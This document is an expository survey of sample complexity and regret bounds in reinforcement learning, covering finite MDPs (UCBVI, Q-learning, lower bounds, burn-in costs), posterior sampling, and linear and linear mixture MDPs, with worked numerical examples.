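# Sample and regret bounds for reinforcement learning: finite problems, linear models and neural networks

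## What do sample complexity and regret measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. It tries to collect as much reward as possible. Reinforcement learning theory uses mathematics to study how much experience the agent needs. Its main results are upper bounds, which guarantee that a particular algorithm acts nearly optimally after a certain number of attempts, and lower bounds, which show that any algorithm needs at least a certain number. The two nearly match when the states are few enough to list or the problem has a known linear structure. For neural networks, the usual choice in practice, researchers have proved comparable bounds only under strong assumptions.

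### Episodes, policies and values

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of S states, A actions, a reward for each state and action, and transition probabilities under which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the episodic version, the agent begins each of K episodes in a starting state and acts for H steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the total reward in an episode is at most H.

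An example MDP has two states, *low* and *high*, and each episode starts in *low* and lasts three steps. In *low*, the action *wait* gives a reward of 0.3 and keeps the agent in *low*. The action *try* gives no reward but moves the agent to *high* with probability one half. In *high*, both actions give a reward of 1 and keep the agent there.

A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state and step. Its value function V gives the expected reward from a state until the end of the episode. Its Q-function gives the expected reward from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards. For the optimal policy, marked with a star, the Bellman equation ties each step to the next:

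Q⋆ₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ max over a′ of Q⋆ₕ₊₁(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the random next state and Q⋆ is zero after the last step. Anyone who knows the probabilities can solve this backwards from step 3:

| Step | *wait* in *low* | *try* in *low* | either action in *high* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.65 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.3 + 0.65 = 0.95 | ½ × 2 + ½ × 0.65 = 1.325 | 3 |

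The best plan is to try at steps 1 and 2, then wait at step 3 if still in *low*. It earns 1.325 on average. The Bellman operator takes any next-step function f, not only Q⋆, and returns the current-step function given by the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. A learning agent cannot calculate the best plan at first because it does not know the transition probabilities. It must estimate them, or the Q-function itself, from experience.

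### Regret and sample complexity

Regret is the total reward lost while learning. If the agent plays policy πₖ in episode k, its regret after K episodes is the sum over k of V⋆(s₁) − V^πₖ(s₁), where s₁ is the starting state. In the example, an agent that always waits earns 0.9 per episode, so it loses 0.425 each time, or 42.5 over a hundred episodes. An agent whose regret grows in proportion to K has in effect stopped learning short of the optimum. If regret grows like √K, the average loss per episode shrinks to zero.

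Sample complexity measures how quickly an agent finds a good policy, regardless of how much reward it loses while learning. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann, 2022) gives the usual definition. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC ("probably approximately correct") if it eventually stops and, with probability at least 1 − δ, returns a policy within ε of optimal. Its sample complexity is the number of episodes it uses before stopping.

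The appropriate measure depends on whom the learner's mistakes harm. For a robot practising in a laboratory, only the final policy may matter, but a doctor choosing treatments cares about every patient. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) points out that regret is a crude summary even when every mistake matters, because a regret of 100 may come from a hundred severe failures or ten thousand trivial ones.

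A bound on regret also gives a bound on sample complexity. If an algorithm's expected regret over K episodes is at most C√K, where C depends on the size of the problem, then its expected loss per episode averages at most C/√K. A policy chosen uniformly at random from the K it used therefore has an expected shortfall of at most C/√K, and this bound falls to ε when K reaches C²/ε². With C = 50 and ε = 0.1, that takes 250,000 episodes, and halving ε quadruples the number.

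That guarantee bounds the expected shortfall. We can get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds ε with probability at most its mean divided by ε. The average loss must then fall to εδ, which raises the number of episodes to C²/(ε²δ²). For δ = 0.01, that is ten thousand times as many episodes, although Tirinzoni and colleagues note a refinement that reduces the dependence on δ to the square of log(1/δ).

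The reverse conversion, from sample complexity to regret, is harder because an agent that aims at one fixed ε may stop improving once it reaches that target and keep losing up to ε in every later episode. If the number of episodes K is known in advance, tuning ε to K gives regret of order K^(2/3), not √K. Dann and colleagues recover √K from a stronger property, uniform-PAC, which limits the number of episodes with a loss above ε for every ε at once.

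### Three kinds of access to data

The number of samples needed also depends on how the learner can obtain them. In the online setting, it must play whole episodes and observes a state only by reaching it. With a generative model, in effect a perfect simulator, it can choose any state and action and receive a sampled reward and next state. Lattimore's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning Theory*, add an intermediate case in which the learner can return to any state it has already seen, as a program can by reloading a saved position in a simulated game.

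The difference can be very large. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) describes an MDP in which only one action at each of the first H/2 steps keeps the agent on the path to the reward. After a single error, the agent gets no reward for the rest of the episode. An agent that acts at random until it first sees a reward has a 1/A^(H/2) chance of reaching it in each episode. With four actions and twenty steps, that is about once in a million episodes. A generative model removes the difficulty because the learner can query every state and action in turn.

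The third kind of access is a fixed dataset, with no further interaction. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the examples of patients and students, who are hard to simulate well and whom experiments can harm. The learner is limited by coverage, which is how well the data represent the states and actions that a good policy visits. If the records in the two-state example come from someone who always waited, the learner can't find out from them what *try* does, however many there are. If instead 2% of the records show *try* in *low*, the ratio of the optimal policy's frequency to the data's is 25, because the optimal policy takes that action in that state on half of its steps on average. The number of samples in Jiang and Xie's basic bound grows in proportion to the largest such ratio.

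Most of the theory of exploration concerns the online setting. Unless a bound names another kind of access, it counts online episodes.

### Optimism

An online learner has to explore. The simplest setting that shows this is the two-armed bandit, an MDP with one state, one step and two actions. Suppose arm X gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and arm Y with probability 0.5, and the reward is otherwise 0. A greedy learner pulls each arm once and then always pulls the one with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the first pull of X gives 0 and the first pull of Y gives 1. The average of Y then stays above zero, so the learner never returns to X and loses 0.1 per round on average compared with always pulling X. Its expected regret therefore grows in proportion to K.

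An optimistic learner avoids this problem by putting a confidence interval around each arm's average and pulling the arm with the highest upper limit. By Hoeffding's inequality, after n pulls the true mean lies within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the average with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose Y has averaged 0.52 over a hundred pulls and X has averaged 0.25 over four. At δ = 0.05 the upper limits are about 0.66 for Y and 0.93 for X, so the learner tries X again. The pull adds no regret if X is the better arm, and if it isn't, X's interval shrinks and the learner soon stops pulling it.

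The proof that this works is short, and nearly every regret proof for an optimistic algorithm has the same structure. While the intervals hold, the best arm's mean is no higher than its own upper limit, which is no higher than the upper limit of the chosen arm. The loss in a round is therefore at most the full width of the chosen arm's interval, 2√(L/(2n)), where L is a logarithm of order log(K/δ), large enough to make the intervals valid in all K rounds at once. This bound depends on the uncertainty about the chosen arm but not on the best arm's unknown mean. Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is at most 2√N, summing the widths over both arms gives a regret of at most 4√(LK), plus at most 2 for the first two pulls.

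In an MDP the learner applies the same idea to whole environments. Among all the MDPs consistent with its data so far, it finds the one where the best policy has the highest expected reward, and follows that policy. The loss in an episode is then at most the difference between the policy's expected reward in that MDP and its expected reward in the real one. Other designs exist, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) shows that optimism can fail for general classes of functions.

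### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the worst case

The bandit result is an upper bound because it limits the regret of one named algorithm to at most 4√(LK) + 2 with high probability, whatever rewards the two arms give. A lower bound means that for every algorithm, there is some problem on which its regret is at least a given amount. For example, two bandits might differ only in which arm is better, by a margin of 1/√K. The average of n random rewards fluctuates by about 1/√n, so even K pulls cannot reliably separate the two cases. In at least one of them, the learner spends a constant fraction of its rounds on the worse arm and loses 1/√K each time, so its regret is of order √K.

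So √K is the right rate for two arms, up to the logarithm L. The notation Õ(√K) hides constant factors and powers of logarithms. It does not hide powers of H, S or A, because the dependence on such quantities can be large. Jiang and Xie warn against treating everything except ε as a constant, using the example of importance sampling, a standard method that evaluates a policy by reweighting whole trajectories collected with another policy. The number of samples it needs grows with the usual 1/ε², but also includes a factor that can be as large as 2^H when the data come from choosing between two actions at random. With twenty steps, that factor is about a million.

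These bounds are worst-case, or minimax, bounds, so they hold for every problem of a given size. Jin and colleagues proved that the worst-case regret of an optimistic version of Q-learning, a classic algorithm that updates a table of Q-values after each step, is within a factor of √H of the lower bound for finite MDPs. Instance-dependent bounds are smaller on easier problems, such as those where the best action is far better than the rest. They describe typical behaviour better, but are harder to convert into PAC guarantees, because the averaging argument requires the number of episodes to be fixed in advance and the number needed depends on the unknown MDP. Tirinzoni and colleagues constructed an MDP on which one algorithm's average regret falls below εδ after a number of episodes that grows only logarithmically with S and A, while every (ε, δ)-PAC algorithm needs a number proportional to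 SA.

### Function classes, realizability and completeness

When states are camera images or board positions, a learner sees most of them at most once, so it cannot estimate the value of each state and action separately. Instead, it generalizes by choosing its estimate from a function class, such as the linear functions of some features or the neural networks of one architecture. The natural requirement is realizability, which means that the class contains the true function, here Q⋆ at each step. Realizability is enough for the usual guarantees in supervised learning, where each example comes with its correct label, but often not in reinforcement learning. Many proofs therefore also assume Bellman completeness, which means that the Bellman operator maps every function in the class to another function in the class.

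Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, stress that adding functions to a class never hurts realizability but can destroy completeness. This can happen even with two states, a single action and no rewards. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. The true Q-function is zero in both states, so the class that contains only (0, 0) is realizable and complete. Adding the function (1, 2) keeps the class realizable but makes it incomplete. Both states lead to state 2, where this function equals 2, so the Bellman operator turns it into (2, 2), which is not in the class. The class remains incomplete after adding every multiple of (1, 2), which makes it a linear class with one feature. Completeness returns only when the linear class also includes the constant functions, and hence all pairs of numbers.

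The loss affects fitted Q-iteration, the prototype of many deep reinforcement learning methods. The algorithm uses least squares to fit a new function to the observed reward plus the best value at the next state under f, its current estimate of the next-step values. Suppose f is (w, 2w) for some small error w, and the data contain both states equally often. The targets are 2w in both states, and the best-fitting multiple of (1, 2) has coefficient 6w/5. Each backward step therefore increases the error by a fifth, and twenty steps multiply it by about 38, even with unlimited data. In problems without a fixed horizon, the iteration can diverge. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy that this can happen with infinite data, exact minimization and a one-feature linear class that contains the true function.

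Completeness prevents this because it ensures that the class contains the correct answer to every regression, leaving only statistical error. Researchers still disagree about how strong an assumption it is. Jiang and Xie show that if the true MDP belongs to a known collection of candidates, one can build a complete class by repeatedly adding the images of its functions under each candidate's Bellman operator, which increases its size only mildly. The resulting class may not resemble any that practitioners would use, though, and using a larger network, the usual remedy for a poor fit, may worsen the violation of completeness. In a linear MDP, where rewards and transitions are both linear in known features, completeness follows from this linearity. In the tabular setting, with a separate entry for every state and action, the class contains every function, so both realizability and completeness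 hold.

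## How many episodes does a finite MDP require?

In a finite MDP, the learner can keep separate statistics for every state and action, so the number of episodes it needs in the worst case depends only on the number of states S, the number of actions A, the episode length H and the target accuracy ε. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, it needs SAH³/ε² episodes if the transition probabilities can change from step to step, and SAH²/ε² if they are the same at every step. Researchers took about two decades to find algorithms that reach these rates.

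### From E³ to UCBVI

In 1998, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published E³, one of the first reinforcement learning algorithms with a proof of efficiency. It labels a state as known once the agent has visited it often enough to estimate its transitions, then either follows the best plan through known states or heads for an unknown one. R-max, by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, merges the two cases by planning as if every action with too few trials led to the maximum reward forever. Such algorithms have PAC-MDP guarantees, which means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of times the agent follows a policy more than ε worse than optimal is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and log(1/δ). But requiring a fixed number of trials wastes data, because an action's results don't affect the plan until the agent has tried it that many times.

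UCRL2, which Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer published in full in 2010, uses all the data by keeping a confidence set around each estimated transition distribution. The sets shrink with every visit, and the agent plans in the most favourable MDP they allow. In an episodic problem with the same transitions at every step, its regret is of order S√(AH³K). *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) improved this to √(SAH²K) for large K, the best possible rate up to logarithms. Its algorithm, UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), places confidence intervals on values, which are single numbers, instead of on transition distributions with S entries each.

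### UCBVI step by step

The derivation is simplest when transitions may vary by step and the agent knows the rewards. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a full proof for this case. Before each episode, UCBVI counts the number of times N that the agent has taken action a in state s at step h, and records how often each next state followed. Write PV for the average of a function V over the true next-state distribution, and P̂V for its average over the observed frequencies. Working backwards from the last step, the algorithm computes

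Q̂ₕ(s, a) = min{ H, rₕ(s, a) + P̂V̂ₕ₊₁ + b },  V̂ₕ(s) = max over a of Q̂ₕ(s, a),

where b is a bonus of order H√(L/N) and L is a logarithm of order log(SAHK/δ). Actions with no data get the maximum value, H. The agent then plays the action with the highest Q̂ at every step.

The two-state example with *low* and *high* shows why the bonus is necessary. At step 2, *try* is worth 0.65 and *wait* is worth 0.6. Suppose the agent has tried four times at that step and succeeded once. Even if it knows the step-3 values exactly, it estimates the value of *try* as ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.3 = 0.475. Without a bonus, it would switch to waiting and collect no more data that could correct the error. A bonus of at least 0.175 raises the estimate to at least the true value.

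The first part of the proof shows that every estimate is optimistic, meaning that Q̂ is at least Q⋆, by induction from the last step backwards. After step H both values are zero. If V̂ₕ₊₁ is at least V⋆ₕ₊₁ in every state, then

rₕ + P̂V̂ₕ₊₁ + b ≥ rₕ + P̂V⋆ₕ₊₁ + b ≥ rₕ + PV⋆ₕ₊₁ = Q⋆ₕ.

The first inequality holds because averaging preserves order. The second is Hoeffding's inequality, which applies because V⋆ₕ₊₁ is a fixed function with values between 0 and H. The logarithm L makes the second inequality hold for all states, actions, steps and episodes at once. The cap at H does not affect the argument because Q⋆ never exceeds H.

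Optimism means that the loss in an episode is at most V̂₁(s₁) − V^π₁(s₁), where π is the policy that the agent plays. Both terms now concern the same actions, so we can subtract their Bellman equations at each state and action the agent visits:

V̂ₕ − V^πₕ ≤ b + (P̂ − P)V̂ₕ₊₁ + P(V̂ₕ₊₁ − V^πₕ₊₁).

The last term is the same difference one step later, averaged over the next state. Replacing this average with the difference at the state the agent reaches adds zero-mean noise, whose total over K episodes grows at most logarithmically with S and A. Repeating the argument to the end of the episode leaves a sum of bonuses and model errors (P̂ − P)V̂.

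The model errors are hard to bound because V̂ depends on the same data as P̂, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. The analysis of UCRL2 bounds the error for every function between 0 and H at once, which adds a factor of √S to the bound. Azar and colleagues instead split V̂ into V⋆ and V̂ − V⋆. The first part contributes at most b, as before. The second contributes a product of two errors that both shrink with more data, and this product is at most P(V̂ − V⋆)/H plus a term of order SH²L/N. The 1/H term multiplies the difference by 1 + 1/H at each step, and so by at most e ≈ 2.72 over H steps. Regret is therefore at most a constant times the sum of the bonuses, plus smaller terms.

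We can bound the sum of the bonuses by counting visits. A combination of state, action and step that the agent visits n times contributes 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n ≤ 2√n to the sum of 1/√N. There are SAH combinations and KH visits, and the bound is largest when the visits are spread evenly, at K/(SA) each. The sum is therefore at most 2SAH√(K/(SA)) = 2H√(SAK). Multiplying by H√L gives a regret of order √(SAH⁴K), up to logarithms. The terms of order SH²L/N add a further S²AH³, times factors that grow only logarithmically with K, because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is of order log n.

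### How variance removes a factor of √H

This bound is still too large by a factor of √H. The Hoeffding bonus allows for the next state's value to vary over the full range from 0 to H at every step, but independent variations that large cannot occur at all H steps of an episode, because the total reward is at most H. Bernstein's inequality accounts for this by using the variance of the next state's value, Var, which gives a bonus of order √(Var·L/N) + HL/N.

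By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of √(Var/N) over all visits is at most √(Σ 1/N) × √(Σ Var). The first sum is at most 2SAH log₂K. For the second, Chen and colleagues show that the expected sum of the variances in one episode is at most H². The agent's expected total reward changes with each new state in an episode. These changes are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most H² because the total reward is between 0 and H. Over K episodes the second sum is therefore about KH², and the regret is of order √(SAH³K). Bounding each variance separately by H² would allow the second sum to be as large as KH³, which would give √(SAH⁴K) again.

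We can check the identity in the two-state example. The optimal policy earns a total of 2, 1 or 0.3 with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, so the variance of the total is 0.517. At step 1, the next state is worth 2 or 0.65 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 0.456. At step 2, the agent is still in *low* half the time, and the next state is then worth 1 or 0.3, which adds 0.061 on average. Step 3 adds nothing, so the variances from the three steps also sum to 0.517.

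The algorithm does not know V⋆, so it uses the observed variance of V̂ instead. This breaks the induction, because a larger value function can have a smaller variance and hence a smaller bonus. Azar and colleagues added a third term to the bonus to compensate. Chen and colleagues use a simpler remedy from a later algorithm, MVP (Monotonic Value Propagation). They make the coefficient of the H/N term large enough that raising V̂ never lowers the estimate plus its bonus.

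If transitions are the same at every step, the learner can pool data across steps and has to estimate only SA distributions instead of SAH. The same calculation then gives √(SAH²K).

### Why no algorithm can do better

*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) proves matching lower bounds by constructing an MDP that contains a large bandit problem. The agent starts in a waiting state, where it can stay for up to about H/3 steps. When it leaves, its actions take it down a tree of states to a leaf, where it picks one last action. It then moves to a good or a bad state and stays there. The two states are equally likely, except that one combination of leaving time, leaf and final action raises the probability of the good state slightly, to ½ + η. Only the good state gives rewards, one per step, and they begin late enough that waiting doesn't reduce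 the total.

The agent therefore has on the order of HSA alternatives and can test one per episode. Telling a coin with bias η from a fair one takes about 1/η² tosses. An agent that misses the right combination loses about Hη per episode, so finding a policy within ε of optimal requires detecting η ≈ ε/H. This takes about H²/ε² episodes for each alternative, or SAH³/ε² in all. For regret, the hardest value of η is about √(HSA/K), for which K episodes are barely enough to find the right combination. The agent loses about Hη in most of them, for a total of order √(SAH³K). When transitions cannot vary by step, no leaving time can be special, so only SA alternatives remain and the bounds fall to SAH²/ε² and √(SAH²K).

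For an MDP with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, a policy within ε = 1 of optimal loses at most 5% of the maximum total reward of 20. The benchmarks are 400 × 20³ = 3.2 million episodes if transitions vary by step and 400 × 20² = 160,000 if they do not. These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, which are large enough to matter. For example, the lower bound that Domingues and colleagues proved for varying transitions includes a factor of 1/3,456.

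A learner with a generative model needs SAH⁴/ε² sampled transitions in the worst case, which in this example equals the number in 3.2 million episodes. Chen and colleagues conclude that for small ε, optimistic exploration needs almost no more transitions than learning with a generative model.

### Learning without a model

UCBVI stores an estimate of every transition probability, which takes S²AH numbers, or 800,000 in the example. Q-learning stores only the SAH = 8,000 Q-values. The optimistic version that Jin and colleagues analysed updates one entry after each step, moving it towards the observed reward plus the current value of the next state plus a bonus. On the t-th visit to an entry, the new target gets a weight of (H+1)/(H+t). This is larger than the 1/t of an ordinary average because early targets rely on next-step values that are still far too optimistic, and an ordinary average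 would pass that error back through all H steps. The larger weight in effect discards all but roughly the latest 1/H of the data. This loss of data causes the extra factor of √H in the algorithm's regret, which is of order √(SAH⁴K) even with a variance-based bonus.

Later variants of Q-learning removed the √H, but only for very large K. According to Chen and colleagues, it is still an open question whether a model-free algorithm can be optimal for all problem sizes while keeping its memory advantage.

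### Why lower-order terms matter

UCBVI's regret bound of √(SAH³K) + S²AH³ matches the lower bound only when the first term is larger, which requires K to exceed S³AH³. Researchers call this threshold the burn-in cost. In the example it is 32 billion episodes, ten thousand times the benchmark of 3.2 million. The corresponding second term in the sample complexity, S²AH³/ε, is 320 million episodes at ε = 1 and stays above the leading term until ε falls below 1/S = 0.01.

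*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares the burn-in costs of earlier algorithms whose leading term is optimal. The last column below gives these costs for the example, without logarithms. UCBMQ, Q-EarlySettled-Advantage and UCB-Advantage are all variants of Q-learning.

| Algorithm | Optimal once K exceeds | S = 100, A = 4, H = 20 |
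|---|---|---|
| MVP | S³AH | 80 million |
| UCBMQ | SAH⁵ | 1.3 billion |
| UCBVI | S³AH³ | 32 billion |
| Q-EarlySettled-Advantage | SAH⁹ | 200 trillion |
| UCB-Advantage | S⁶A⁴H²⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁹ |

Zhang and colleagues removed the burn-in requirement. They proved that, for every K, a modified version of MVP has regret of at most min{√(SAH³K), HK} up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound. HK is the most regret any agent can have, and it is the smaller of the two terms when K is below SAH. The corresponding sample complexity is SAH³/ε² episodes for every ε.

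The obstacle was again the dependence between P̂ and V̂. Because of it, earlier proofs of optimal regret for model-based algorithms gave useful bounds only once the amount of data far exceeded S². The modified algorithm re-estimates a transition distribution only when the number of visits reaches a power of two, and uses only the visits since the previous update. Each estimate therefore changes at most log₂K times, which leaves few enough possible patterns of updates that the proof can consider each one separately and add up the failure probabilities.

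The bound holds for every K, but its constants are large. The algorithm's bonus includes the term (544/9) × H log(1/δ′)/N, where N is the number of visits to a given combination of state, action and step, and δ′ is a small failure probability that depends on S, A, H and K. In the example, with δ = 0.01 and a million episodes, log(1/δ′) is about 50. This term alone exceeds H until N reaches about 3,000, and until then the cap sets the estimate to H regardless of the data. Visiting all 8,000 combinations 3,000 times each takes at least 1.2 million episodes.

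### The remaining logarithms

Logarithmic factors can also be large. The regret bound of Zhang and colleagues contains log(SAHK/δ) to the power 5/2. At 3.2 million episodes, log K alone is about 15, which would multiply the bound by 15^(5/2), or nearly 900.

*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) gave the first algorithm whose expected regret is of order √(SAH³K) for large K, with no logarithmic factor. The usual bonus contains a fixed logarithm because it must keep every estimate optimistic in all K episodes, and this logarithm multiplies the whole sum of bonuses. The new bonus, adapted from the bandit algorithm MOSS, contains a logarithm that shrinks towards 1 as visits accumulate. Some estimates now fall below the true value, so the induction no longer works. Zamir and colleagues instead bound the average size of these shortfalls and show that their total contribution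 to the regret is also of order √(SAH³K). They credit ChatGPT with helping to remove factors of log H and log S.

This improvement brings back the burn-in requirement, through a second term of order S²AH³(log K)². The result also includes a sample complexity bound that matches the lower bound, including its dependence on log(1/δ), but only for ε below about 1/(S log²(eHSA)). In the example, ε would have to be below about 0.0001 on a scale of 0 to 20. The case in which transitions are the same at every step remains open.

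### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling is another way to explore efficiently, besides optimism. It extends an idea that William Thompson proposed for bandits in 1933. The agent starts with a prior distribution over MDPs and updates it with the data it collects. Before each episode, it draws one MDP from the updated distribution, called the posterior, and plays the optimal policy for that MDP. Actions the agent knows little about look good in some draws, so it tries them from time to time.

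The standard measure here is Bayesian regret, the expected regret when the true MDP is drawn from the same prior. Given the data, the true MDP and the sampled one then have the same distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. The proof uses this equality in place of optimism to write the expected loss in an episode as the expected difference between the values of a single policy in the two MDPs.

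Until 2026, the sharpest bounds for unmodified posterior sampling needed extra assumptions, such as a prior that treats different states and actions as independent. In *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, Goo and Hong (2026) proved a Bayesian regret bound of √(SAH³K) + S²AH², up to logarithmic factors, for every prior. They compare both the sampled and the true transitions with the observed frequencies. Only one term then has an extra factor of √S. It involves the difference between the two value functions, which shrinks with more data, so the extra factor affects only the S²AH² part of the bound. The guarantee is an average over the prior, so it does not cover a particular MDP that the prior makes very unlikely. It also assumes that the agent can sample exactly from the posterior, which may be hard for complicated priors.

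### Very long episodes and problems without episodes

Part of the dependence on H comes only from the scale of the rewards. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1 instead of H, the bound for unchanging transitions becomes √(SAK). This is also the lower bound for contextual bandits, in which each episode has a single decision. The match suggests that planning over many steps makes learning no harder in the worst case, but the best earlier bound with this leading rate still contained log H.

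*Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed that factor and proved a regret bound of Õ(√(SAK) + S⁸A³), with no H even in the logarithms. H is hard to remove because one set of transition estimates has to be accurate for H different value functions, one for each number of remaining steps. Covering them separately introduces log H into the bound, and covering all possible functions introduces a factor of S. But with non-negative rewards, a state's optimal value never rises as the number of remaining steps falls. Rounding the values down to multiples of a small number x therefore leaves at most 1 + S/x distinct functions, however long the episode. The full proof needs more careful rounding, because this simple version can inflate the variance.

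This result settles a theoretical question more than a practical one. With 100 states and 4 actions, S⁸A³ is 6.4 × 10¹⁷. Regret over K episodes cannot exceed K on this scale, so the bound is trivial for any K below that number. The result also does not extend to transitions that vary by step, because the number of distributions to learn then grows with H.

Some problems have no episodes, and the agent returns to a starting state only if its own actions take it there. Regret is then the difference between T times the best long-run average reward and the reward the agent collects over T steps. A mistake can lose more reward if it takes a long time to undo, so the bounds depend on the diameter D, the expected number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. UCRL2 has a regret of order DS√(AT), and the lower bound is √(DSAT). Later work replaced D with the span,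 which is never larger than D and is the largest difference in long-run total reward between two starting states.

The only earlier algorithm that was both optimal and efficient to run reached the optimal rate once T exceeded span¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰. For 100 states, 4 actions and a span of 20, that is about 10¹⁰⁵ steps. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, reduced the threshold to span × S³A, or 80 million steps in this example, for an agent that knows the span in advance. They also proved that if the agent doesn't know the span, the lower-order term must grow with the square of the span. The leading term of their bound depends on how random the transitions are, and in a deterministic MDP the regret hardly grows with T.

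### Worst-case and gap-dependent bounds

Many instance-dependent bounds depend on how much worse the wrong actions are. The gap of an action is the reward lost by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. In the two-state example, waiting has a gap of 0.375 at step 1 but only 0.05 at step 2. In a two-armed bandit with gap Δ, an optimistic learner pulls the worse arm about (log K)/Δ² times, so its regret is of order (log K)/Δ instead of √K. Similar logarithmic bounds exist for finite MDPs, and the corresponding sample complexity bounds in Steier (2025), *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, replace the factor SA with a sum weighted by the gaps. The lower bound of √(SAH³K) still holds, because for each K there is an MDP whose gaps are just too small to detect in K episodes. The logarithmic bound can also be larger than the √K bound when K is small. Ignoring constants, a bandit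 with a gap of 0.05 has a regret of 276 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √K, but after ten thousand rounds the figures are 184 and 100.

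## What does linear structure buy?

The tabular bounds grow with SA, so they are useless for a game such as Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ states (Neu and Vakili, 2024, *Recent Advances of Statistical Reinforcement Learning*). The best-understood way to generalize across states is to assume that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. The number of episodes needed then depends on d, H and ε, but not on the number of states.

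### Linear MDPs

Each state and action has a known feature vector φ(s, a) with d entries. In a linear MDP, as Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, define it, the transition probabilities and rewards at step h are

Pₕ(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μₕ(s′)⟩,  rₕ(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θₕ⟩.

The brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The agent knows φ but not the vectors μₕ(s′) and θₕ. By convention, φ(s, a) has length at most 1.

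Two features are enough for the example with *low* and *high* if the agent knows the rewards. Let φ be (1, 0) for *wait* in *low*, (0, 1) for both actions in *high*, and (½, ½) for *try* in *low*, with μ(*low*) = (1, 0) and μ(*high*) = (0, 1). An agent that has seen what follows waiting in *low* and acting in *high* can then work out where *try* leads without ever choosing it, which it could not do if it kept a separate estimate for each state and action.

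The main benefit appears in the Bellman equation. For any function V of the next state,

rₕ(s, a) + PₕV(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θₕ + Σ μₕ(s′)V(s′)⟩,

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The right-hand side is linear in φ no matter how complicated V is. In the example, the optimal values at step 2 are 0.65 in *low* and 2 in *high*, so the weight vector for the expected next value is (0.65, 2). For *try* at step 1 this gives ½ × 0.65 + ½ × 2 = 1.325, as before. It follows that every policy has a linear Q-function and that the linear functions of φ satisfy Bellman completeness. The agent needs only d weights per step, even though the vectors μₕ(s′) contain dS unknown numbers and no finite amount of data could determine them all when S is infinite.

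The assumption is strong, however. Neu and Vakili cite a result of Lee and Oh that if each state and action can lead to at most U different next states, then d must be at least S/U, rounded down. To see why, suppose we pick state–action pairs one at a time, each with a possible next state that none of the earlier pairs can reach. Each pair can reach at most U states, so reaching all S takes at least S/U pairs. Their transition distributions are linearly independent, and d features can produce at most d independent distributions. A puzzle with a million states and deterministic moves therefore needs a million features.

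### Linear mixture MDPs and linear Bellman completeness

In a linear mixture MDP, the features also depend on the next state, so that Pₕ(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a, s′), θₕ⟩, where φ is known and θₕ is an unknown vector of d numbers for each step h. For example, the agent might have d simulators and know that the real environment is a weighted mixture of them, in which case θₕ contains the weights.

Neither model implies the other at the same dimension, as the case d = 1 shows. In a linear MDP with one feature, φ must be constant because the probabilities sum to 1 for every state and action. Every action in every state then has the same distribution over next states, but that distribution is unknown and can have S − 1 free parameters. In a linear mixture MDP with one feature, different actions can have entirely different effects, but the agent knows them all in advance. Learning in a mixture model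 also requires averaging a value function over next states under each of the d base models. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) points out that this can be computationally demanding or intractable.

Linear Bellman completeness is Bellman completeness for the class of linear functions of φ. It places no condition on other functions, which makes it weaker than the linear MDP assumption. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, prove that every linear MDP satisfies it, but that some MDPs that satisfy it are not linear. Suppose an MDP has one action, no rewards, and a single feature equal to 1, ½ and 0 in states 1, 2 and 3. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to itself or state 3 with equal probability, and state 3 leads to itself. The expected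 next feature is always half the current one, so the Bellman operator maps w × φ to (w/2) × φ. But this is not a linear MDP with one feature, because that would require every state to have the same transition probabilities.

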